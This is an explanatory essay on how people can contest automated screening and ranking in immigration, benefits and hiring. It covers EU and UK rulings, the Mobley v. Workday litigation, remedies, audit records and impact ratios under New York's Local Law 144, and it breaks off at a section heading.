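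A foreign objection resembles a red rating in that the suspicion did not start with the deciding officer. But an objection on these grounds is itself a reason for refusal, while an officer may still approve a file rated red. A visa office could therefore argue that it only has to explain why the officer refused, and need not mention the rating. That argument is fair if the officer reached an independent view, but much weaker if the officer distrusted an ordinary bank statement because of the rating.

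The second ruling concerns air passengers. Airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares it with databases and with fixed criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the European Commission's own assessment indicated that five out of six people flagged this way were false matches.

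EDRi thought this error rate was reason enough to reject the automated analysis altogether, but in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the underlying directive, subject to strict conditions. A person must review every match individually. The unit may not pass a match on if the review produces no reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory. The criteria must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against them. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged someone.

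The Court then held that the authorities may keep the criteria and the program secret during the administrative procedure, but the person must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the person, except where there is a threat to state security.

When an official clears a false match within minutes, prompt review probably protects the passenger better than a letter would. Writing to all 600 people would alarm 500 innocent people and warn the other 100. This argument does not apply to System C, where a red rating can affect an application for weeks and the applicant already knows the office is examining it.

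The third ruling concerns a phone company that refused to give a customer, CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain data. A Viennese court suspected that the agency had not actually assessed her this way.

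In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have produced a different result.

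System C could easily give that kind of explanation, such as "your file would have been amber if you had been in your job for two years instead of eighteen months." This helps the applicant decide when to reapply, but it does not show that the rating was wrong, which is the difference between recourse and contestability. An explanation is much more useful for a challenge if the office has to admit that a different passport would have changed the rating.

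The Court also ruled that an organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must hand it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. The expert in CK's case had wanted her to have other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. Under the ruling, she will probably have to rely on a regulator or judge to examine such data for her.

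This right to an explanation belongs to people subject to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it covers System C only if officers draw strongly on the colour rating. But the rating is also personal data about the applicant, and the Court noted that CK could use the ordinary right of access to obtain the profile the agency had created. A visa applicant should likewise be able to request the rating, unless an exemption applies, even if no one has to explain it. In practice, few applicants will request it if they don't know it exists.

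### The British visa tool and its withdrawal

Outsiders knew little about how the streaming tool worked, despite ICIBI's reports on it, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked the High Court to stop its use.

Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the charity's barristers, describes how the Home Office's streaming tool gave applicants of "suspect" nationalities a higher risk score. Officials examined their applications more intensively and sceptically, and took longer over them. JCWI argued that the tool was irrational and discriminated unlawfully, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before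 Judicial Review* (2020). The government's lawyers replied on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. BBC News reported that the Home Office rejected the claimants' description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

Because the Home Office withdrew the tool before a hearing, no judge decided whether applicants should have known their colour rating or the reason for it. The challenge came from organisations with lawyers, and an applicant who received an ordinary refusal would have had great difficulty bringing it.

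The replacement, CARS, was still routing visitor applications in 2025, and its published description had been partly wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice required organisations to explain what they actually did. That requirement would help with such errors, but UK courts no longer have to follow the court's new rulings.

### A tool that suggests whom to pursue

The Home Office also uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) on people already in the UK. It uses rules to search immigration records and list cases by priority, each with a recommended next action that a caseworker can accept or reject. The Home Office maintains that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail.

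EIN, citing the Guardian, reports that the Home Office has used its IPIC tool widely since 2019–20 and does not specifically tell people that the tool is processing their cases. Those people do not learn where it ranked them or why, and they cannot point out an error before an official acts.

In October 2023 someone asked the Home Office for IPIC's data protection assessment, its training materials and the information it shows to caseworkers. The Home Office released some of this in redacted form, including parts of the user guides almost a year later. The requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) upheld the remaining redactions.

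The ICO also accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC "is not trained" and does no profiling. But a system that is not trained can still profile people, because hand-written rules can also evaluate them. The Dutch state's lawyers thought most of the finance ministry's sample rules did so.

In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International asked the ICO to examine the matter as a data protection issue. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) covers IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. It alleges that migrants receive inconsistent and contradictory information, and that the tools' design encourages staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Privacy International's account of the complaint recorded no outcome as of May 2026.

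### Canada and the EU's travel authorisation

Canadian courts have focused more on the officer's decision than on the software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who was refused a work permit objected to the use of Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files. The Federal Court said that an officer had made the decision, and that the question was whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence.

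This approach protects an applicant who was refused for reasons that make no sense, since the court can cancel the refusal without knowing anything about Chinook. It does less for an applicant whose officer wrote plausible reasons after reading a summary that left out an important document. That applicant can point to the document but may never find out why the officer overlooked it, and the next applicant could have the same problem. The court's reasoning would apply equally to Canada's visa triage, where an officer also makes the final refusal.

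The legislation for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, includes more of these protections. ETIAS covers visitors who do not need a visa, and the EU scheduled its launch for the last quarter of 2026. Software compares each application with security databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. The rules check for combinations of characteristics, such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation, that the authorities associate with a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. If nothing matches, the system grants the authorisation automatically.

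If an application does match, officials examine it and may ask for more information or an interview. They may not refuse it automatically because of a risk indicator. A refused applicant must receive the ground for the refusal and information about appealing, but one of the possible grounds is just an "illegal immigration risk". The applicant would learn hardly more from those words alone than R.N.N.S. learned from the sixth box, so by the reasoning in that case the notice should also include the essence of the officials' concerns.

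### Whether disclosure helps people evade checks

The Home Office argued mainly that IPIC should stay secret because people could use the details to make sure their own cases had low priority. The requester replied that people can know what a tool recommends without knowing how it reaches the recommendation. To evade it, they would need details such as the weight of each factor, and would have to control those factors. The ICO, which had read the withheld material, thought disclosure would be likely to help people avoid immigration control.

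Local Government Lawyer's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP* describes a request to the UK's benefits department, the Department for Work and Pensions, for data protection assessments. The department redacted them, arguing that full disclosure would make crime harder to prevent and detect. The Information Commissioner's Office agreed, and the requester appealed to a tribunal.

The evasion argument is stronger for some factors than for others. Suppose IPIC gave low priority to people without a passport, because officials cannot easily remove them from the country. Publishing that rule would give some people a reason to destroy their passports, and officials could do little about it. But hardly anyone can change their nationality to get a better visa rating, so the argument was weakest for the factor that caused most of the controversy over the streaming tool.

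Telling people the criteria can also change their behaviour in ways an office should want. When British clerks sorted visa applications by hand in 2020, they asked, among other things, whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income. Someone earning £20,000 who knew this might lie about the cost of a £2,500 trip, but might instead book a cheaper hotel and bring the cost below £2,000. An officer can tell the difference by asking for the bookings.

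An office with a real evasion problem can delay giving its reasons or make them more general. Delay suits an investigation in progress. If immigration officers plan to visit a workplace next week, they can reasonably wait until afterwards to explain how they chose it. More general reasons suit a rule that stays the same. Delay does not protect such a rule, because an agent who files 500 visa applications a year can collect the explanations and work out what gets a file rated red.

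A more general reason gives such an agent less information to use. The office could write that it needs better evidence of employment, without revealing the two-year threshold. The applicant would then know what to send, while the agent would learn only that employment matters, which is already obvious from the application form. The office can still show the exact rule to a court or regulator, as the Court of Justice required for trade secrets and passenger criteria.

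The ICO's decision does not rule out this kind of individual notice. The ICO treated disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act as disclosure to the whole world, and pointed out that people can still ask for the data held about them. A good reason to keep a rulebook from the public may not justify withholding a red rating from the person who received it.

### Reasons written by a language model

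An office may be tempted to save money by having AI write the reasons it gives people. Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, oppose this for tools that score a benefit claim by comparing its words with those of past claims. Such a tool may be unable to give a reason that a person could follow. A language model could write a fluent explanation in the style of earlier decisions, but the explanation would not describe what produced the score.

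Suppose System C used a tool like this and rated a file red because its wording resembled that in the files of people who had overstayed. A language model then reads the file and writes that the applicant's savings look low. The applicant sends proof of more savings, but the rating does not change, because savings did not affect it. The applicant might have been better off with no explanation, because they would at least have known there was something to ask about.

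The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed accepting AI-written judicial opinions if expert judges cannot tell them from human ones. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that writing reasons also helps check a decision. A judge explaining a conclusion may reread the statute and discover that the conclusion is wrong. If a program immediately supplies arguments for the judge's first impression, the judge loses that chance to catch the mistake.

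Pasquale and Malgieri, writing in 2023, based their case partly on the claim that language models merely predict the next word and do not understand what they write. Models have improved greatly since then, and this is now the weaker part of the argument. The objection to invented reasons does not depend on it, because even an excellent human lawyer would be making up reasons if they had to justify a score without knowing how the tool had calculated it.

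For the same reason, their argument should not rule out every use of AI in writing letters. If System C is a decision tree, it can record that the file turned red at the question about employment. A language model could then restate that reason in plain language, or in the applicant's own language, without inventing one, and an official could check the letter against the record.

Pasquale and Malgieri would waive individual reasons when a scoring tool speeds up or grants the most deserving claims, subject to regular audits, because nobody can rationally contest receiving a benefit. They would never let the tool refuse a plausible claim. Faster approval could help many people. In one group of about 1.04 million American disability claimants, 36% succeeded at first and 59% eventually, so well over 200,000 people probably waited too long for benefits they were due.

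The exception works well for an award, but less well for a place in a queue. When a tool moves some people to the front, as in the Social Security Administration's fast track, they have nothing to contest, but those who wait have a reason to ask why it did not select them.

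## How to contest a step that left no decision

Suppose System A's employer is unusually open and tells an applicant that its software ranked them 300th out of 1,000. The applicant now knows more than most people in that position, but nobody has to open the application just because the applicant complains. To contest a step like this in practice, a person needs five things:

- an identifiable act to challenge
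- knowledge that the act happened
- evidence that it was wrong
- a respondent with power over it
- a remedy that restores the option the person lost

### The five needs in hiring

Someone who is refused a benefit usually has most of these, because the refusal letter gives reasons and comes from an office that can still pay.

An employer can deny having rejected an applicant whom its software ranked 300th. It is therefore better to challenge the ranking itself, which happened at a definite time and kept the recruiter from seeing the application. Few applicants would know about the ranking, because they hear nothing whether a recruiter read the CV, the software ranked it too low to be seen, or the employer cancelled the vacancy.

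The applicant cannot see the other 999 CVs or how the tool compared them with the applicant's own. An employer that bought the tool can read the application but may be unable to explain the score. The vendor can correct the model but cannot offer anyone an interview. Somebody else will probably have the job within a few weeks.

### Suing the company that made the tool

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, has tested several of these needs. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and got none of them. One job required much the same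 qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for the same company. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, so the court first had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable. Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. It made no difference whether a person or a program carried out the function.

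Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in SCHUFA, where the person would otherwise have had no effective recourse against either the bank or the credit agency.

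The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software has taken no part in choosing whom to hire.

Mobley also argued that Workday was an employment agency, but the court rejected this. The law defines an agency as a business that regularly procures workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and screening people who have already applied does not count as procuring them.

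His claims of intentional discrimination failed too, because he had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. He could continue with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

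### The ranking as a common policy

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Members of such a collective action must be in a similar position. Workday argued that these applicants were not, because they had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, which used the software in different ways.

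Lin found that the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants was a common policy. The question of whether that system disadvantages people over 40 has a single answer, even if some employers give its results more weight than others. Workday also said it made no recommendations, but its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a tool could be part of a hiring decision without automatically rejecting anyone.

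This matters for people in the position of System A's 950. Lin identified the injury as having to compete on "unequal footing", which happens when the tool scores the application. The members did not need to have been rejected by the same person, or to show at this point that they would otherwise have got the job.

Finding the members of the collective has been difficult. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. In July 2025 Lin added applicants whom a second product, HiredScore, had scored or ranked. The trade publication HR Dive reported that Workday had to list the customers that had switched on the AI features. That December the court approved a plan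 for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined. If 100 million were eligible, that would be about one in 6,700.

### The 2026 rulings and the position in December

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them, HR Dive reported. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order had changed very little.

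The rewritten claims survived in June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs could use California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday is responsible for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first prove that each employer is liable. According to HR Dive, the disability claim comes from a cancer survivor with asthma. She alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave.

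Lin removed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools on its own applicants. She removed both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, so their removal does not show that either was wrong. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

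The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the 10 November response in which Workday opposes the classes and asks Lin to break up the age collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

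Workday mainly argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. This is a serious point, because a score cannot have harmed people who were never scored. But applicants cannot see which features an employer has switched on, and the records that would show this belong to Workday and its customers. If applicants had to prove they were scored before they could get those records, hardly anyone could bring a claim.

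Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, and most still would if a tool halved older people's chances of an interview. Comparing interview rates by age would therefore be a better test.

The plaintiffs' expert has not done that, because the data they obtained does not include ages. Graduation dates on CVs might give a rough estimate of age, much as the tax researchers estimated race from names and neighbourhoods.

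### Treating the score as a report

Job applicants have also sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This federal law covers credit reports as well as other reports that companies sell to employers, such as background checks. The applicants argue that a score of their suitability counts as such a report.

If a court accepts this, the law applies well before anyone decides whom to hire. An employer must tell applicants that it may obtain a report and get their written permission. The company that compiles the report must generally let them see their file and investigate anything in it they dispute, usually within 30 days. These rights depend on there being a report, so the applicant ranked 300th could use them without showing that anyone had rejected them or that the tool was biased. The Act also requires an employer to give applicants a copy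 of the report before acting against them because of it, but this again raises the question of whether leaving an application unopened counts as a decision.

A supplier can reply that it does not sell reports and only provides software that employers use to assess their own applicants. An employer that builds its own System A has a stronger reply, because it does not report to anyone else. The Act also excludes "risk scores or predictors" from the right to see a file, and a company could argue that this covers suitability scores.

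Disputing a score is also harder than disputing a fact. If the file lists two years of experience instead of twelve, the company can correct it. If the file contains a suitability score of three out of five, it is unclear what the correct number would be. The law is probably most useful for exposing the facts behind a score.

### What a right to contest could look like

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed a more general right to challenge individual AI decisions, through procedures modelled on due process. This right would add to the testing and supervision of whole systems, which most American proposals at the time relied on.

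They classify such rights in two ways. A right can be a precise rule or an open standard, and it can guarantee only a procedure or also say what should count as a successful challenge. Combining these gives four types, which for System A might look like this:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds for success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A recruiter must reread an application within seven days if the applicant asks. | The recruiter must also add the applicant to the shortlist if the tool missed a required qualification. |
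| Standard | The employer must offer a suitable opportunity to contest the ranking. | The employer must also correct a ranking that was unfair. |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision without saying how or on what grounds. An open standard like this can suit a dispute over a long-term benefit, where there is time to argue about what is fair. In hiring, the employer may fill the job before the two sides agree on what "suitable" means, so a rule with a short deadline seems better. If the rule set only a deadline, the recruiter could glance at the application and confirm the result, which is a reason to also specify some grounds on which a challenge succeeds.

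Kaminski and Urban write about a right to contest decisions, which would help the 950 only if the law also counted a low ranking as a decision.

### Why an explanation is not enough

Even a good procedure fails if the applicant has no evidence to show the recruiter. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade an organisation, by its own standards, to reverse a result.

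Suppose an employer wants to interview anyone who has more than a 60% chance of doing a job well. In the paper's notation, *x* is the true information about a person, *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with that information would do the job well, and *τ* is the threshold, here 0.6. The employer should interview the person if *p(x)* > *τ*. In practice, the employer has only a model's estimate of the probability, and recorded information that may contain mistakes.

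This allows two kinds of wrong result. An applicant with a true probability of 70% might score 40% because software misread their CV. The employer has then broken its own rule, and Freiesleben and colleagues call the result epistemically contestable. Another applicant, with a true probability of 50%, might be rejected under the rule even though they would have done the job well, which makes the result normatively contestable.

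Common explanation methods show how a person's score would change if some detail about them changed. An applicant might learn that an extra year of experience would have lowered their score, which looks absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a result proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. The applicant's own score could still be right, so the result alone doesn't give the employer sufficient reason to reverse it.

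They identify three kinds of evidence that do give it one:

- Equally good models disagree about the person.
- The organisation recorded something about the person incorrectly, and the correct information would change the result.
- The organisation overlooked evidence that should override the prediction.

Mobley's allegation that he was already doing a similar job for the same company is close to the last kind, because already doing a job is one of the best predictors of being able to do it.

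The test assumes a fixed threshold, which System A does not have. An applicant who proves that their score should rise from 40 to 65 gains nothing if the person in 50th place scored 70. Disagreement between models also makes the test hard to apply. Suppose five equally good models each choose a top 50, and together they name 120 people. Seventy of those people are missing from the employer's list, though at least one model chose each of them. The employer cannot put all 120 in a top 50, but it could read all 120 applications.

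Applicants can also get some of this evidence more easily than the rest. They know their own work history, so they can spot a mistake if the employer shows them what its software recorded, but they cannot build a rival model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence. In the United States, people mostly depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant material, but discovery has limits. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes how the court in the Workday case protected bias-testing data but made Workday produce documents relevant to what it knew about possible demographic disparities.

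### One applicant and ten thousand applications

Suppose many employers use the same tool, System A, as happens in practice. For each application, it gives younger applicants a 2% chance of an interview and equally qualified older applicants a 1% chance. After 100 applications, an older person has about a 37% chance of having had no interviews, compared with about 13% for a younger person. Someone with 100 rejections therefore cannot tell whether the tool is biased or they have been unlucky, and neither can a judge who looks only at that person's record.

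With 10,000 applications from each group, younger people would get about 200 interviews and older people about 100. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 35. A gap of 100 would therefore make unequal treatment obvious to anyone who had the data, provided the groups were equally qualified.

A group can also afford to investigate. Landau and colleagues, writing about government systems, note that many people cannot pay for a lawyer and that free legal services have very little capacity. Someone challenging the loss of one interview would rarely find it worthwhile to hire a statistician.

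Public enforcement could fill some of this gap, but it has become less likely in the United States. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using the disparate impact theory in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

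Collective cases are less likely than individual challenges to reveal a mistake about one person. If software read "2015" as "2025" on one CV, the error would not show up in an average of 10,000 applications, but the applicant could point it out in a minute. A group can also win a change to the tool too late to help most of its members.

### Remedies for the 950

Suppose System A's employer discovers that the tool counted part-time experience as no experience. It could respond in five ways.

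**Human rereading.** Reading all 950 unopened applications at five minutes each would take about 79 hours. If 40 of them mention part-time work, reading only those would take less than three and a half hours. The recruiter should read them without seeing the rank, to avoid automation bias.

**Re-entry to the pool.** Rereading an application does little good if the recruiter likes it but has no interview to offer. An applicant whose challenge succeeds needs to rejoin the process at the stage where they left it, which is possible only while the job is open.

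The employer can correct the tool and run it again on all 1,000 applications. This treats everyone alike, including people who never complained, but it requires the employer to have kept the applications and the version of the model it used. Landau and colleagues recommend version control and thorough records so that an agency can reproduce a challenged result. An employer needs them too, because if it cannot reproduce the first ranking, it cannot tell which changes come from the correction.

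Money is the main remedy left once someone else has the job, but one lost chance is worth little. An applicant wrongly left out of a shortlist of 50 for a single job has lost roughly a one-in-50 chance. If the job was worth $30,000 more to them than their alternative, the chance was worth $600. A thousand such claims together would come to $600,000, enough to pay lawyers and get a vendor's attention. Under Title VII, the main US federal law on job discrimination, compensatory damages require intentional discrimination, so a disparate impact claim can lead to back pay and a court order but not to compensation for distress.

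**Changing the tool** protects the most people, but only future applicants. The employer can partly make up for that by inviting the 40 to apply for its next similar vacancy and promising that a recruiter will read their applications.

One objection is that adding someone to the shortlist displaces someone else. If the corrected ranking brings 12 new people into the top 50, 12 others drop out. They have done nothing wrong, and may reasonably complain that the employer changed the order after telling them they were on the list.

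But the employer chose the number 50 for convenience. It can read 62 applications with one more hour of work, without dropping anyone. Interviews are harder to add, and only one person can get the job, so eventually one applicant's success does mean that another loses it. The applicant who loses it was ahead only because of a mistake and has a weak claim to keep that advantage. The objection is much stronger after someone has started work. Dismissing them would seriously harm a person who did not cause the error, so it would be fairer to give the wronged applicant damages or priority for the next vacancy.

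The other objection is that rereading takes time. With AI, all 950 could send a well-written request for review with almost no effort, so a right to rereading on demand could use up the 79 hours that the tool was supposed to save. Small employers might respond by closing vacancies after the first 100 applications, which would replace one arbitrary filter with another.

Requiring applicants to give a specific ground for a challenge, such as a misread qualification, would reduce the number of reviews. Applicants could meet that requirement only if the employer showed them what the software had recorded. If recruiters reread the first 20 contested applications and find that the tool was wrong about eight, the employer should look for the cause and check similar applications without waiting for more complaints. Finding no errors would give the employer some reason to keep later reviews short.

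Correcting mistakes before the ranking affects anyone would be easier still. The employer could email each applicant the qualifications and dates that the software extracted from their CV, and allow three days for corrections before ranking the applicants. The applicant whose twelve years of experience were recorded as two could then fix the error while all 50 places were still open. This would not reveal bias in the model.

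## Audit rights over screening and selection systems

If a screening system marked down everyone who had taken a career break, letting applicants correct their own details would not help them. The dates on each CV would already be right, and the pattern would appear only across many applications.

An auditor can look for patterns such as the uneven flagging of benefit claimants described earlier, even without a complainant or a formal decision. Appeals would not reveal this uneven flagging.

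### The records an auditor needs

To audit a screening or selection tool properly, an auditor needs six kinds of record:

- the whole pool, including people who withdrew and applications that nobody opened
- each case's score or category, and the version of the tool that produced it
- the thresholds, or the point in the list where staff stopped reading
- which files staff opened
- when staff overrode the tool, and in which direction
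- what happened later, such as the result of a check or how well a new employee did

Suppose an employer kept only its shortlist of 30 men and 20 women. If 300 men and 700 women had applied, the screening tool selected 10% of the men and about 3% of the women. If 700 men and 300 women had applied, it selected about 4% of the men and 7% of the women. An auditor who has only the shortlist therefore cannot tell which sex was selected at a lower rate.

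### Cases with no known outcome

The last kind of record is the hardest to get, because an organisation usually learns how a case turned out only if it hired the person or checked the claim. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a known outcome. An employer might truthfully report that 90% of the people its tool recommended did well in the job, but the figure would be just as high if the tool had also turned away thousands of equally good people.

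Tools that learn from past cases have the same problem. Amsterdam trained Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, entirely on past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although the city's ordinary process flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. The model had learned from a group with an unusually high share of suspicious cases, which probably helps explain why it later flagged too many people.

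An organisation can fill much of this gap by examining a random sample of the cases it would otherwise ignore. Suppose a tool rejects 10,000 job applications, and recruiters read a random sample of 400 without seeing the scores. If they find 20 suitable people, or 5%, the tool probably rejected about 500 suitable people in all. Allowing for chance, the true number is likely to be between roughly 300 and 700 (3% to 7%). At five minutes a file, reading the sample takes about 33 hours, compared with 833 for all 10,000.

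The sample also gives an estimate of the tool's recall. If the tool passed 1,500 suitable people and rejected about 500, it kept about 75% of them.

The recruiters must not choose the 400 themselves. If they reread the applications that came closest to passing, they would probably find more than 20 suitable people and overestimate the loss. A sample of 400 may also be too small to give a precise estimate for a minority. If 40 of the 400 applicants are over 60 and two of those are suitable, the rate is again 5%, but the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. To narrow that range, the employer would have to reread more applications from older people. Rereading also shows only whom a careful recruiter would have approved, and some of those people might have done the job badly.

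Random sampling in risk selection means checking some people whom nobody suspects. This is a real burden, but everyone has the same chance of bearing it. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) recommends random sampling to the national tax service in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). The service can compare its tools' selections with a random sample to see whether the tools select too many people from some group. The authority also expects the service to show that its tools help it find more violations than random checks alone would.

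### The impact ratio

Auditors of hiring tools usually report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths test for adverse impact.

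The impact ratio is easy to calculate and needs no access to the tool's code, but it does not measure whether the tool chose the right people. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are suitable, and the tool selects 40 people from each group. It selects 36 of the suitable men but only 16 of the suitable women, which is no better than chance. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, although the tool has rejected 24 suitable women and only four suitable men. A low ratio can also suggest bias where there is none, if one group had fewer suitable applicants.

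The result also depends on which score cutoff the auditor uses. For tools that give scores, New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply through System A, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio would be 1. But if the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications, and 40 are from men and 10 from women, the selection rates are 8% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.25.

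Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. In the example where the tool selected 50 men and 40 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 150 and their ratio to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits published in New York that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. The figure was 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else.

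### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year, and employers must publish a summary of it. The audit must cover sex and race but does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to act on a low one.

Gerchick and colleagues recount that an early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt, or uses no such tool.

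Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real applicants. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit containing few or none of its own applicants. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could not compare the two.

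In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

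All 32 companies had published an audit, so the department was looking for violations among companies that had at least tried to comply. An employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it would not have been included. The department relied on complaints to find other violations, although applicants often do not know that a tool has ranked them.

The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look proactively for employers that might be breaking the law, or to find out why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more structured if the department keeps its promises. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25*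 (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Who may inspect

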